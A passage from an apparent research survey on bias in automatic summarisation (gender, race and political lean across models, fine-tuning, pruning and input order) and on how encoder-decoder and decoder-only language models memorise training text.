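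The same models were biased when they decided directly from the full texts. They favoured women, younger applicants and African-Americans, most strongly when the text stated these characteristics. A model's bias can therefore affect its decisions without affecting what it selects for a summary. However, the texts were so short that a summary could keep most of the arguments, which limited how biased the selection could be.

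Huijzer and Chen also tried instructions meant to reduce bias. One stated rules of equality, another warned of the serious consequences for the applicant, and another told the model it was an expert in unbiased judgement. For summaries only, they tried asking for an extractive summary. The best instruction combined the rules and the expert role with step-by-step guidance. In the decision task, it reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. Huijzer and Chen do not report effects for summaries, where there was too little bias to reduce.

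Averages can hide some kinds of bias. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four chat models write nearly a million summaries of CVs, varying only the applicant's name across eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing how well the applicant suited the job. To separate the effect of the name from random variation, they also ran each prompt twice with the same name.

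The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the name changed. Average length differed between groups by less than one word, and average sentiment by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The assessments varied slightly more with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. Some hiring decisions that a language model made from the summaries also changed, but no group consistently gained or lost. A comparison of group averages, such as the inclusion score, would show no bias, even though an applicant could still miss an interview because of a name.

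### Which facts about a person survive

Steen and Markert's inclusion score measures whether a summary mentions a person. The subject of a care record always appears in the summary, so bias can only affect what the summary says about them. Rickman (2025) examined this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using the records of 617 older people in London. Llama 3 produced a gender-swapped version of each record, and BART, T5 and the decoder-only models Llama 3 and Gemma summarised both versions.

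BART and T5 sometimes selected different information for men and women. In one pair of summaries, BART wrote that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out for the man. BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men. Such counts slightly overstate the evidence because Rickman had each model summarise every record at six different lengths, so the same odd choice can be counted several times.

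Llama 3 showed no significant differences, while Gemma showed the most. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. One summary listed a man's "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of the same record for a woman referred to "subsequent health complications". A social worker who read only the summaries might think the man needed help more urgently.

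The differences between summaries about men and women came from what the models left out or described vaguely, rather than from invented details. Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a term had no basis in the record, out of nearly 1.6 million opportunities. For a care agency, a low hallucination rate would therefore be poor evidence that summaries treat men and women alike.

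A model must use even more judgement when summarising longer and more personal texts. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of 154 interviews, each about 3,500 words long, in which black and white Americans told their life stories. One man described early success at school and a later slide into addiction connected with his family, but the summary said his whole life had revolved around addiction. Another summary attributed "hatred for white people" to a black interviewee who had described having few positive encounters with them while growing up.

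Subbiah and colleagues found that the models framed stories and picked out themes differently depending on the speaker's race and gender, including stereotypes about men expressing emotion. Because the stories were from real life, the groups may have told different kinds of story, a problem that Steen and Markert removed by rewriting their articles. Comparing each summary with its own interview partly corrects for this. Subbiah and colleagues also gave the models the same interview with and without a statement of the speaker's race and gender, so a consistent change in the themes must come from that statement.

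## Whose opinions and which politicians a summary favours

For a single news article, Steen and Markert could ask whether each person had the same chance of being mentioned. A summary of several hundred posts by different people also has to convey how opinion is divided. If it leaves out one side, it misleads readers even when every sentence is accurate. Researchers detect this by comparing the mix of views in the summary with a target mix, but they disagree about what the target should be.

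### Proportional and equal representation

Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, define two targets. Proportional representation requires each group's share of the summary to match its share of the input. Equal representation gives every group the same share of the summary, regardless of its share of the input.

Suppose ten posts discuss a new tax, seven from the left and three from the right, and a summariser writes four sentences that each express one side's view. One way to score the summary is to subtract the left's actual share of the sentences from its target share. A score of zero is fair, a negative score means the left got too much space, and a positive score means the right did.

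| Sentences (left / right) | Proportional target (70% left) | Equal target (50% left) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 3 / 1 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 4 / 0 | −0.30 | −0.50 |

If 70% of the source material is left-leaning, a four-sentence summary split evenly between left and right meets the standard of equal representation but gives the left 20 percentage points less than its proportional share. No four-sentence summary can be exactly proportional, because it would need 2.8 left-leaning sentences. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) distinguishes the fairness of one summary from fairness across a collection of summaries, where these rounding errors can cancel out.

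Dash and colleagues also describe a looser form of proportionality, which a US regulator uses to judge hiring. A group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. Even the most nearly proportional summary in the table narrowly fails this test. It copies three of the seven left-wing posts (43%) and one of the three right-wing posts (33%), a ratio of 0.78.

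The proportional standard suits a reader who wants to know what most of the writers think. However, the people who post most may not share the views of the wider public. The equal standard protects small groups, but it can make a fringe view look as common as a popular one.

Neither equal representation nor avoiding adverse impact guarantees that a summary keeps the important content. Women wrote 62% of a set of 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, and only women reported serious side effects such as heart palpitations. SumBasic, an older extractive program, picked 27 tweets by women and 23 by men. This split is close to equal, but it has an adverse impact on women because the program picked their tweets at a lower rate than men's. Dash and colleagues do not recommend one standard over the other.

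### Political bias in the pre-trained models

Huang and colleagues used the proportional standard to trace political bias from pre-trained models into summaries of tweets. Their test tweets came from the 2016 US presidential election. They treated 1,309 tweets that supported Donald Trump or attacked Hillary Clinton as right-leaning, and 658 that supported Clinton or attacked Trump as left-leaning. From these they built 300 inputs of 20 tweets each. A third of the inputs were evenly split, a third were 75% left-leaning and a third were 75% right-leaning.

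Because the summaries were abstractive, the researchers could not simply count which tweets a model had copied. Instead, GPT-3.5 split each summary into single claims, and a RoBERTa classifier with 92% accuracy on tweets labelled each claim left or right. The bias score is

$$\text{SPD}_{2nd} = \frac{(P_{TL}-P_{TR})-(P_{SL}-P_{SR})}{2}$$

where $P_{TL}$ and $P_{TR}$ are the left and right shares of the tweets, and $P_{SL}$ and $P_{SR}$ are the same shares of the summary. Because each pair of shares adds up to 1, the formula reduces to $P_{TL}-P_{SL}$, the same score as in the tax example. On an evenly split input, a score of −0.2 means that 70% of the summary leaned left.

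Huang and colleagues tested two sizes of BART, three of T5 and four of GPT-2, which is decoder-only. To measure intrinsic bias, they had the models summarise tweets before any fine-tuning. When the tweets were evenly split, most scores were close to zero. When most of the tweets leaned right, every model over-represented the left, with scores from −0.20 to −0.35. The large BART scored −0.23, meaning that about 48% of its summary content leaned left, compared with 25% of the tweets.

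Huang and colleagues interpret this as a left-leaning bias, but some of it may be poor summarising. A model that ignored its input and always wrote an even mix would score 0 on the evenly split inputs, +0.25 on the left-leaning ones and −0.25 on the right-leaning ones. The smaller BART's scores were fairly close to this, at −0.03, +0.12 and −0.23. Averaging the three scores cancels this effect and leaves a lean of −0.04 for the smaller BART, −0.06 for the larger one and −0.14 for the middle-sized T5. The models seem to lean left before fine-tuning, but BART does so only slightly.

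### What fine-tuning added

The researchers then adapted each model using about 2,200 clusters of tweets on COVID-19 and politics, with human-written summaries. They compared full fine-tuning, adapters, prefix-tuning and last-layer training. For evenly split inputs, the table gives the left-leaning percentage of the summaries, which would be 50 for a fair summariser. The percentages are calculated from the published scores for the encoder-decoder models.

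| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prefix-tuning | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART base | 53 | 76 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| BART large | 52 | 79 | 55 | 58 | 66 |
| T5 small | 54 | 69 | 85 | 75 | 68 |
| T5 base | 64 | 63 | 47 | 72 | 63 |
| T5 large | 52 | 62 | 62 | 99 | 58 |

For BART, training fewer parameters clearly reduced the bias. Adapters kept the summaries close to balanced and, in the large model, scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 than full fine-tuning (31.95 against 31.20). Adapters also produced fewer false nationalities than full fine-tuning in Ladhak and colleagues' tests of BART.

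T5 does not follow the same pattern. Adapters made the small T5 much more biased, and last-layer training hardly differed from full fine-tuning in the small and middle-sized versions. Across all nine models, including GPT-2, adapters produced less bias than full fine-tuning in eight, while prefix-tuning did so in only five.

With prefix-tuning, the large T5's summaries were about 99% left-leaning even when three quarters of the tweets leaned right. This probably does not reflect a political preference. The output barely changed with the input, and its ROUGE-1 score was almost five points lower than with full fine-tuning. The model may have repeated some stock wording that the classifier happened to label as left.

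Huang and colleagues conclude that the differences between models after adaptation mainly reflect intrinsic bias, but this is hard to reconcile with the BART results. On evenly split inputs, the smaller BART's score went from −0.03 before fine-tuning to −0.26 afterwards, so fine-tuning added most of the lean. The human-written summaries may themselves have favoured the left. Running the same classifier on those summaries and their source tweets would test this.

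Fine-tuning topics also affected bias. When Huang and colleagues trained the large BART on COVID-19 or elections alone, its summaries became more biased with adapters (62% and 66% left-leaning) but much less biased with full fine-tuning (57% and 58%). They infer that methods which train few parameters need examples on varied topics. The adapter results fit this explanation, but last-layer training also changes relatively few parameters, and its summaries improved from 66% left-leaning to 54% and 53%.

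Another strange result is that full fine-tuning gave 57% or 58% on either topic alone but 79% on both together. The combined set was larger, so the model may have moved further from its starting point. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the gap, and repeating each run several times would help to test this.

### Swapping Biden and Trump

In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) changed only the politician named in each text, whereas the tweet study compares groups of people who wrote different things. They collected news articles from 2020 and 2021, of which 157,648 mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden and 85,952 mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each man's name with the other's, and in further tests with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's.

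Four summarisers processed both versions of each article. PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet are encoder-decoder models, here fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. PreSumm is an extractive system built on BERT, an encoder-only model. Zhou and Tan first measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both summaries. Two eight-word summaries with six matching words would score 12/16, or 0.75. PreSumm's pairs were the most alike, which is expected because it copies whole sentences, and ProphetNet's were the least alike. The summaries differed most when the politician was the main subject of the article, such as in stories about Trump's impeachment or Biden's infrastructure plans.

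The three encoder-decoder models named Trump less often than the other presidents in the same article, a form of inclusion bias. They also used "administration" less often with his name, as if his actions were more personal and less governmental. Most of the models used "Vice President" more often when the article was about Biden, even in articles from 2021, when he was president.

Zhou and Tan do not claim that the summaries are hostile to Trump. Their published tables show the direction and statistical significance of the differences but not their size, and with so many articles even a tiny difference would be significant. They also divided the number of name mentions by summary length, which is a weakness because the encoder-decoder models tended to write slightly longer summaries for Trump. The same number of mentions would therefore give him a lower rate.

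These associations could have come from fine-tuning. The CNN/DailyMail articles date from 2007 to 2015. Biden was vice-president for most of that time, and Trump had not yet held office. The articles would therefore mention "Vice President Biden" and "the Obama administration" many times, but never "the Trump administration" in the sense of his presidency. To separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pre-training, researchers could fine-tune the same BART on news from Trump's first term and repeat the swap.

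### Should both men get the same summary?

Zhou and Tan count any consistent difference in how the model represents the two men as bias, whether or not that difference is a fault. They deliberately leave open what an ideal summary would look like.

The argument for treating the two articles identically is that they differ only in a name. If the summariser is supposed to report the article, nothing else in the text justifies choosing different facts. Different choices could also affect voters who read only the summaries, and no single reader would notice a bias that shows up only across thousands of articles.

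However, an informed reader can learn a great deal from a name. In 2020, "former Vice President" was a helpful description of Joe Biden but would have been false of Trump. Whether an event is news also depends on who is involved. A meeting with a foreign leader may be routine for one president and a reversal of policy for another, so a good editor would summarise the two meetings differently. Some articles become false when the names are swapped, such as a report of Biden's impeachment in January 2020, so unusual summaries of them may be weak evidence of how a model handles real news.

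Knowledge about the two men can justify some of the differences, but not all. Adding a correct title is defensible, although a strict test of faithfulness would count it as unsupported. Calling Biden vice-president in 2021 is an error, caused by the model's outdated knowledge overriding the news. No true fact about Trump obviously justifies naming him less often in a story that is equally about him. Asking experienced editors to summarise both versions of some articles would show how much difference informed people consider appropriate.

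*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that browser summaries were less ideologically biased than the articles, for left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets alike, but that they toned down pro-Republican stances more often than anti-Republican ones. Someone who wants neutral news would welcome the overall reduction. But if a summary should reflect opinions in the same proportion as its source, these summaries misreport opinionated articles, and do so more often when the stance is pro-Republican.

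### Pruned models

The rest of the recent evidence comes mostly from decoder-only models. Developers often shrink these models by pruning (removing weights that seem unimportant), which can change a summariser's bias without any new fine-tuning. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) pruned TinyLlama, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B and had them summarise political tweets and product reviews.

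Many pruning methods use a small sample of text, called a calibration set, to find which weights the model uses. The researchers varied both the pruning method and the calibration set, including sets with views from only one side. The method affected fairness more than the calibration set did. Fairness generally fell as they removed more weights, even where the usual quality scores held up.

They also proposed HGLA, a method that removes weights that matter little for processing the calibration text but strongly affect the model's output. If that text comes from one political side, removing these weights changes the model's summaries but barely affects how it processes that side's views. The researchers hoped the changed summaries would be less biased. They report that HGLA's advantage over Wanda, a standard method, was greater when the calibration text came from the side opposite to the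 model's bias. On Llama 3 with 40% of the weights removed and right-leaning calibration text, HGLA improved the political bias score by 0.17, while Wanda worsened it by 0.13. On TinyLlama with the same settings, HGLA worsened that score by 0.26 but improved the other three fairness measures.

Human judges compared pairs of TinyLlama summaries of reviews, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. HGLA came first with 1,451, ahead of SparseGPT with 1,420. This advantage is small, since it means judges would rate HGLA's summary fairer than SparseGPT's about 54% of the time. The researchers also chose the test setting because HGLA had already improved fairness there.

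### Model size in multi-news summarisation

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, none of which is an encoder-decoder model. Each model summarised groups of news articles about 181 events, and every group included articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. The researchers measured fairness by both standards, using the gap between the political leanings with the largest and smallest shares of the summary's sentences for equal representation, and the distance between the political mix of the articles and that of the summary for proportional representation.

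When the input had equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, where a third would have been fair. The largest Gemma model produced 66% right-leaning content, and the smallest Qwen model produced 54% left-leaning content. All 13 models produced too little centrist content, so the classifier may be partly responsible. It might rarely label a single sentence as centrist. Running it on sentences from the original articles would test this.

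In a statistical analysis, model size explained 81% to 89% of the variation in each of five fairness measures, model family explained 2% to 11%, and the order of the articles explained none. The researchers found no steady trend in fairness as size increased. Only two sizes, 1 and 3 billion parameters, occurred in more than one family. If the analysis treated each size as a separate category, knowing a model's size was almost the same as knowing which model it was, so the high percentages for size mostly reflect differences between individual models.

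The largest Qwen had the second-smallest gap of the 13 models, so it was among the fairest by equal representation, but it was the least fair by proportional representation. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi recommend medium-sized models as the best compromise.

### Does the order of the documents matter?

The finding that order made no difference seems to contradict earlier work on social media. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) used 25 sets of 90 tweets, with 30 tweets each in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. They either shuffled the tweets or grouped them by dialect, then measured how similar the summary was to each group's tweets. The fairness gap is the highest of the three similarities minus the lowest.

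| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| LED | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| PEGASUS | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first five models are encoder-decoders, and their summaries were all most similar to the group whose tweets came first. Shuffling the tweets nearly removed the gap for BART without reducing summary quality. Claude's summaries were always slightly closer to the White-aligned tweets, and this gap hardly depended on order, so shuffling would not help.

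In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) found that article order can affect news summaries. This is evidence against explaining the conflicting results by saying that order matters for tweets but not for news. Ma had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings. The effect was small to moderate, with position explaining 4% to 7% of the variation. Position had no significant effect on the same summaries' scores on ROUGE-L or SummaC, a measure of factual consistency.

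Whether an order effect appears can therefore depend on the measure, and the measures in the 2026 study were poorly suited to finding one. Suppose a summary gives 60% of its space to whichever side comes first and 20% to each of the other two. The gap between the largest and smallest shares is 0.4 in every order, so the equal-representation measure would show no effect, even though the favoured side changes with the order. Olabisi and Agrawal's gap measure has the same limitation when the groups take turns to come first, but they also compared the summary with each group separately and included shuffled tweets.

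The 2026 study's significance tests may also have been too weak. None of its 195 comparisons between article orders was significant, although chance alone would normally produce about ten significant results at the 5% level. The researchers used Student's t-tests, and if these treated summaries of the same event as unrelated, the large differences between events would have hidden small effects of order.

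The measure cannot be the whole explanation, because BART and Claude differed sharply on the same tweets and measure. News summarisers such as BART often learn to favour the start of a text, and newer chat models may do this less. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent effect of position when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 public comments. However, that study did not group the comments by viewpoint, and BART also showed no favouritism when the tweets were shuffled.

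Measuring each summary's similarity to the left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles in the 2026 news data would show whether input order really has no effect on the newer models' summaries. Running BART on the same articles would show how much of the difference comes from the model. Until then, anyone using an encoder-decoder summariser on posts from several groups has good reason to shuffle the posts first.

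## What text pre-trained models memorise, and whether it survives fine-tuning

Memorisation concerns a specific passage, such as a news paragraph or a stranger's telephone number. It differs from the general associations a model learns from many texts, which can lead a summariser to call a French writer Korean. A pre-trained model may be able to reproduce a memorised passage but never do so after fine-tuning for summarisation or translation.

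### Continuing a text and filling its gaps

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a piece of training text extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the words that precede it in the training data. Suppose the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given the first four words and its most likely continuation is "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Extraction is a more serious leak than membership inference because it reveals the text itself.

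The test suits decoder-only models, which learn by continuing text, but not T5, which learns by filling gaps. Carlini and colleagues therefore hid 15% of the tokens in each passage, as in T5's pre-training, and counted the passage as memorised only if T5 restored every hidden token. In a 200-token passage, T5 reads 170 tokens and has to supply the other 30.

This second test is hard to interpret because T5's gaps are short, about three tokens on average. The 30 hidden tokens fall into roughly ten gaps, and a model can fill many of them from grammar and general knowledge, as in "the United (gap) of America". If a model that had never seen the passage could guess each gap correctly 70% of the time, and the guesses were independent, it would fill all ten correctly about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$). The test can also undercount memorisation, because a single synonym makes a passage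 count as not memorised even if the model has retained the rest.

Counting near matches as memorisation does not help with T5-type models, because similarity between three-token fragments is uninformative. For this reason, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Path*, used similarity scores for decoder-only models but not for T5-type ones.

### T5 compared with GPT-Neo

Carlini and colleagues tested T5 models with 77 million to 11 billion parameters on passages from C4, the text the models were pre-trained on. Larger models restored more passages, but the rates were about a tenth of those for decoder-only models of similar size. The 3-billion-parameter T5 restored 3.5% of the passages that occur 100 times in C4. GPT-Neo, a decoder-only model with 2.7 billion parameters, correctly continued 53.6% of the passages that occur 100 times in its training text, the Pile.

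T5 reproduced less of its training text than GPT-Neo, even though its test looks easier. GPT-Neo had to generate 50 consecutive tokens from a 150-token prompt, while T5 had fewer tokens to fill in and was given the text on both sides of each gap. One likely reason is that T5 is trained to predict only the hidden tokens. If a passage occurs 100 times in the training data, a given token is hidden about 15 times, whereas a decoder-only model has to predict it all 100 times. By the same reasoning, BART, which is trained to reconstruct the whole text, might memorise more than T5, but Carlini and colleagues did not test it.

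The tenfold gap between T5 and GPT-Neo may reflect their different training text as much as T5's encoder, so it does not measure the effect of having an encoder. A decoder-only model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on C4 like T5, memorised only 3.6% of the passages that occur fewer than 35 times. Memorisation also varies widely among decoder-only models. Even a 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. OPT's training text overlaps with the Pile, but its developers had removed duplicates.

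Memorisation rose steadily with repetition for GPT-Neo, but the relation was erratic for T5. T5 memorised at least 6.2% of the passages that occur 138 to 158 times in C4, but less than 5.1% of those that occur 159 to 196 times. Carlini and colleagues read the passages and found that the less frequent group consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to predict.

The GPT-Neo experiments included a control for text that is easy to predict. GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile, completed about 6% of the test passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The T5 experiments had no equivalent control, so some of the 3.5% may be text that T5 could predict without having memorised it.

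### Separating the training exercise from the training text

The 2025 multilingual study allows a fairer comparison, because one of its decoder-only models, mGPT-101, was trained on the same text and uses the same token vocabulary as mT5-base, a multilingual T5. Luo and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 passages in each of 95 languages and had every model supply 15 missing tokens per passage. The table gives the percentage of passages in which the model got all 15 right.

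| Model | 35 tokens visible | 85 visible | 135 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-small | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| mT5-base | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| mT5-large | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| mGPT-101 (decoder-only) | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| mGPT 1.3B (decoder-only) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| mGPT 13B (decoder-only) | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.56 |

The tenfold gap disappears when the training text is the same. mT5-base scores lower than mGPT-101 when little of the passage is visible, and higher when more is visible. The two tasks still differ in difficulty, because mT5 fills short gaps while mGPT-101 writes 15 tokens in a row.

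In the study, mT5-large also scored lower than mT5-base at every length, which casts doubt on the idea that bigger encoder-decoders memorise more. But Luo and colleagues noticed that mT5-large often produced broken text when filling gaps, so it may have retained passages that it did not reproduce correctly.

Their main conclusion is that, among similar languages, those with less training text tend to show more memorisation. This holds for the mGPT models. In mT5, the correlation between exact reproduction and the amount of training text was close to zero at all three model sizes (between −0.15 and 0.12), so the evidence does not support extending the conclusion to encoder-decoders.

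Von Arx and Dieudonné (*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, May 2026) isolated the effect of the training objective by training two decoder-only models from scratch. Both used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 design and about 103 billion tokens from the same sources. One was trained only to continue text, while the other was trained mostly on passages whose middle had been moved to the end, so that it predicted the middle from the beginning and the ending. About 5% of the training text came from out-of-copyright books, in excerpts that occurred between 1 and 128 times.

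The researchers then gave both models 100 tokens from a book and checked the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if the model gave the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.1%. Of about 337,000 passages, 3,279 were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the gap-filling model. But the gap-filling model recovered slightly more text in partial matches, and it did better than the ordinary model on short spans when an excerpt had been repeated many times.

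Gap-filling therefore reduced long exact reproduction by about a third, far less than tenfold, and increased partial recovery. A study that tested only one length of text could have found only the decrease or only the increase. The result may not fully apply to T5, which fills many short gaps instead of one long one. When von Arx and Dieudonné replaced the text before the gap with an unrelated passage, recall fell almost to zero, but replacing the text after the gap reduced it less. T5 may depend less on the text before a gap, because its encoder reads both sides before the decoder writes anything.

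### Stock phrases, passages and personal details

Much of what models memorise is harmless. Carlini and colleagues found that the passages every GPT-Neo model could reproduce were mostly code snippets and text such as open-source licences, which appear on many web pages and reveal no one's private information. Reproducing several paragraphs of a news article, however, may infringe copyright, and it also inflates the model's scores if the article is in a test set.

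Personal data can do harm in much smaller amounts, even when it is not reproduced word for word. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a patient who writes to a doctor about a pregnancy and mentions her age, height and weight. A model that lists those facts in slightly different words still reveals them, but a test for exact reproduction would miss it.

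The published rates for T5 and mT5 do not separate these kinds of text, so they are a poor measure of how many personal details the models retain. Luo and colleagues excluded web addresses, repeated strings and long runs of meaningless digits from their test passages, which removed much of the junk that had distorted the T5 results but probably also removed many telephone numbers.

A definition called counterfactual memorisation deals with the stock phrases. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, describe it as the change in a model's predictions that comes from training on a particular example. If $M(f,x)$ measures how well model *f* reproduces passage *x*, then

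$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[M(f,x) \mid x \text{ in training data}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[M(f,x) \mid x \text{ not in training data}\right]$$

If models trained on a passage reproduce it 60% of the time and models trained without it do so 5% of the time, the score is 0.55. For a standard licence clause that occurs in thousands of other documents, the two figures would be almost the same and the score close to zero. But the calculation requires training many models on different subsets of the data. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it takes hundreds or thousands, which is why they used the test that needs less computation.

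### News articles that BART had probably seen

For summarisers, the most specific sign of memorised pre-training text comes from Jiacheng Xu and Greg Durrett's *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, which compares a BART summariser's predictions with those that the pre-trained BART and the summariser itself make without the article. Each prediction is a list of probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The distance between two such lists *P* and *Q* is

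$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is 0 when they agree completely and 2 when they have nothing in common. Xu and Durrett attributed a word to pre-training if the finished summariser was within 0.5 of the pre-trained model but at least 1.5 away from the summariser without the article. The opposite pattern pointed to fine-tuning. On XSum, 2.5% of words fell into the pre-training group and 2.1% into the fine-tuning group. The pre-training group was larger on CNN/DailyMail.

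One CNN/DailyMail summary begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". Without the article as input, the pre-trained BART gave "Jenner" a probability of 99% as the next word. The fine-tuned summariser, also without the article, gave just as high a probability to "Min", the start of "Minogue". Because there are several famous Kylies, the pre-trained model's high probability for one of them suggested to Xu and Durrett that it had been trained on this exact sentence.

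The researchers could not search BART's pre-training text, so they searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages like those developers use for pre-training. In its pages from March to May 2015, they found matches for 512 of the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test summaries (4.46%). A match required more than three shared seven-word sequences, and over 90% of the matches contained large parts of the summary. The matches support their conclusion that BART had memorised some of this text, but the researchers acknowledge that it may only have known which names tend to appear together.

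This is reasonable evidence that BART memorised news text in pre-training, but much weaker evidence that the memory survived fine-tuning. In the published examples, the article contains the word in question, so the fine-tuned summariser could have copied "Jenner" from it. Without the article, the summariser no longer wrote "Jenner". Fine-tuning had either erased the memorised sentence or made BART less likely to produce it, although the summariser might behave differently in normal use, when it has an article to summarise.

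### How the task affects what comes out

Zeng and colleagues measured memorisation in T5-base before and after fine-tuning it for five tasks. They took up to 10,000 inputs from each fine-tuning dataset, gave the model the opening of each (usually 50 tokens) and compared each output with the remaining text of all the inputs. The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched, counting exact copies, paraphrases and condensed versions.

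| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news (Multi-News) | 13.98 | 22.33 |
| Answering patients' messages | 1.60 | 8.27 |
| Judging film reviews as positive or negative | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Translating English into German | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A ready-made BART summariser scored 20.7% on CNN/DailyMail, with only 1.3% in exact copies. The rise for T5 on Multi-News was also mostly paraphrase. Exact copies rose from 3.58% to 4.23%, while the paraphrases that the detection software was least sure about rose from 5.46% to 11.22%, which accounted for about two thirds of the total increase.

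The 13.98% before fine-tuning is the figure relevant to pre-training. Zeng and colleagues ran this test because T5's pre-training data, taken from the web, might have included some of the news articles. That may explain part of the figure, but Multi-News inputs combine several articles about the same event, so a model that merely rewords the opening of one article could match a sentence in another. Stock phrases shared by many news sites would also count as matches. Running the test on news articles published after T5's pre-training would show how often such matches occur without memorisation.

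Zeng and colleagues propose that models memorise more on some tasks than on others because those tasks need more of the input. Their simplified mathematical model represents a text as a grid of numbers, with *d* numbers for each of *D* tokens, built from a smaller grid of *k* by *K* hidden features. A classifier that gives one yes-or-no answer has to learn only $d + D$ numbers, while a summariser that needs all the hidden features has to learn $dk + DK$. For a 500-token text with 768 numbers per token and 50 by 50 hidden features, that is 1,268 numbers for the classifier and 63,400 for the summariser.

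The attention patterns in the fine-tuned T5 models are consistent with this. The decoder spread its attention over most of the article when summarising, but concentrated on a few words when judging reviews. (Xiong and colleagues' survey mistakenly reverses this finding, linking narrow attention to more memorisation.) In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained one T5 to summarise and another to classify the same clothing reviews. The summariser reproduced more of them, so the difference does not come only from the datasets.

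Translation fits this theory poorly, because a translator needs nearly every word of the input, yet the test found no memorisation. The way Zeng and colleagues tested the models may explain this more simply. Given the opening of an English text, a model trained to translate into German will probably respond in German, which cannot match the rest of the text. A model trained to answer "positive" or "negative" can't produce the 50 matching characters that the software required. The low rates show that these systems seldom reproduce their training inputs, but their weights may still retain some of that text.

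Even for summarisation, the rate depends heavily on how the model generates text. It was 22.33% when T5 always chose the most likely next token, and 5.82% when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. The rate also rose with the length of the opening, from 12.25% with 10 tokens to 29.66% with 100. Larger T5 models reproduced more after fine-tuning, but their rates before fine-tuning hardly rose beyond 220 million parameters, so the extra memorisation came mainly from the fine-tuning data.

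Memorisation also depends on the adaptation method. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research that found more memorisation of the fine-tuning data when only a language model's output layer was trained than when small adapters were trained. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2, a decoder-only model, on reports of drug side effects. Memorisation increased with the width of the matrices LoRA adds, but the increases got smaller as the matrices widened.

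### Memorised translations

Raunak and Menezes (2022) did find some memorisation with a test designed for translation. In *Finding Memo*, they trained an encoder-decoder on 48.2 million pairs of English and German sentences. They counted a pair as memorised if the model produced the exact German translation from the training data when given at most the first three quarters of the English sentence. Of 208,242 sampled pairs, 520 (0.25%) were memorised. The rate was 0.17% for pairs that occurred once and 0.72% for those that occurred five times, although the second figure is based on only seven memorised pairs.

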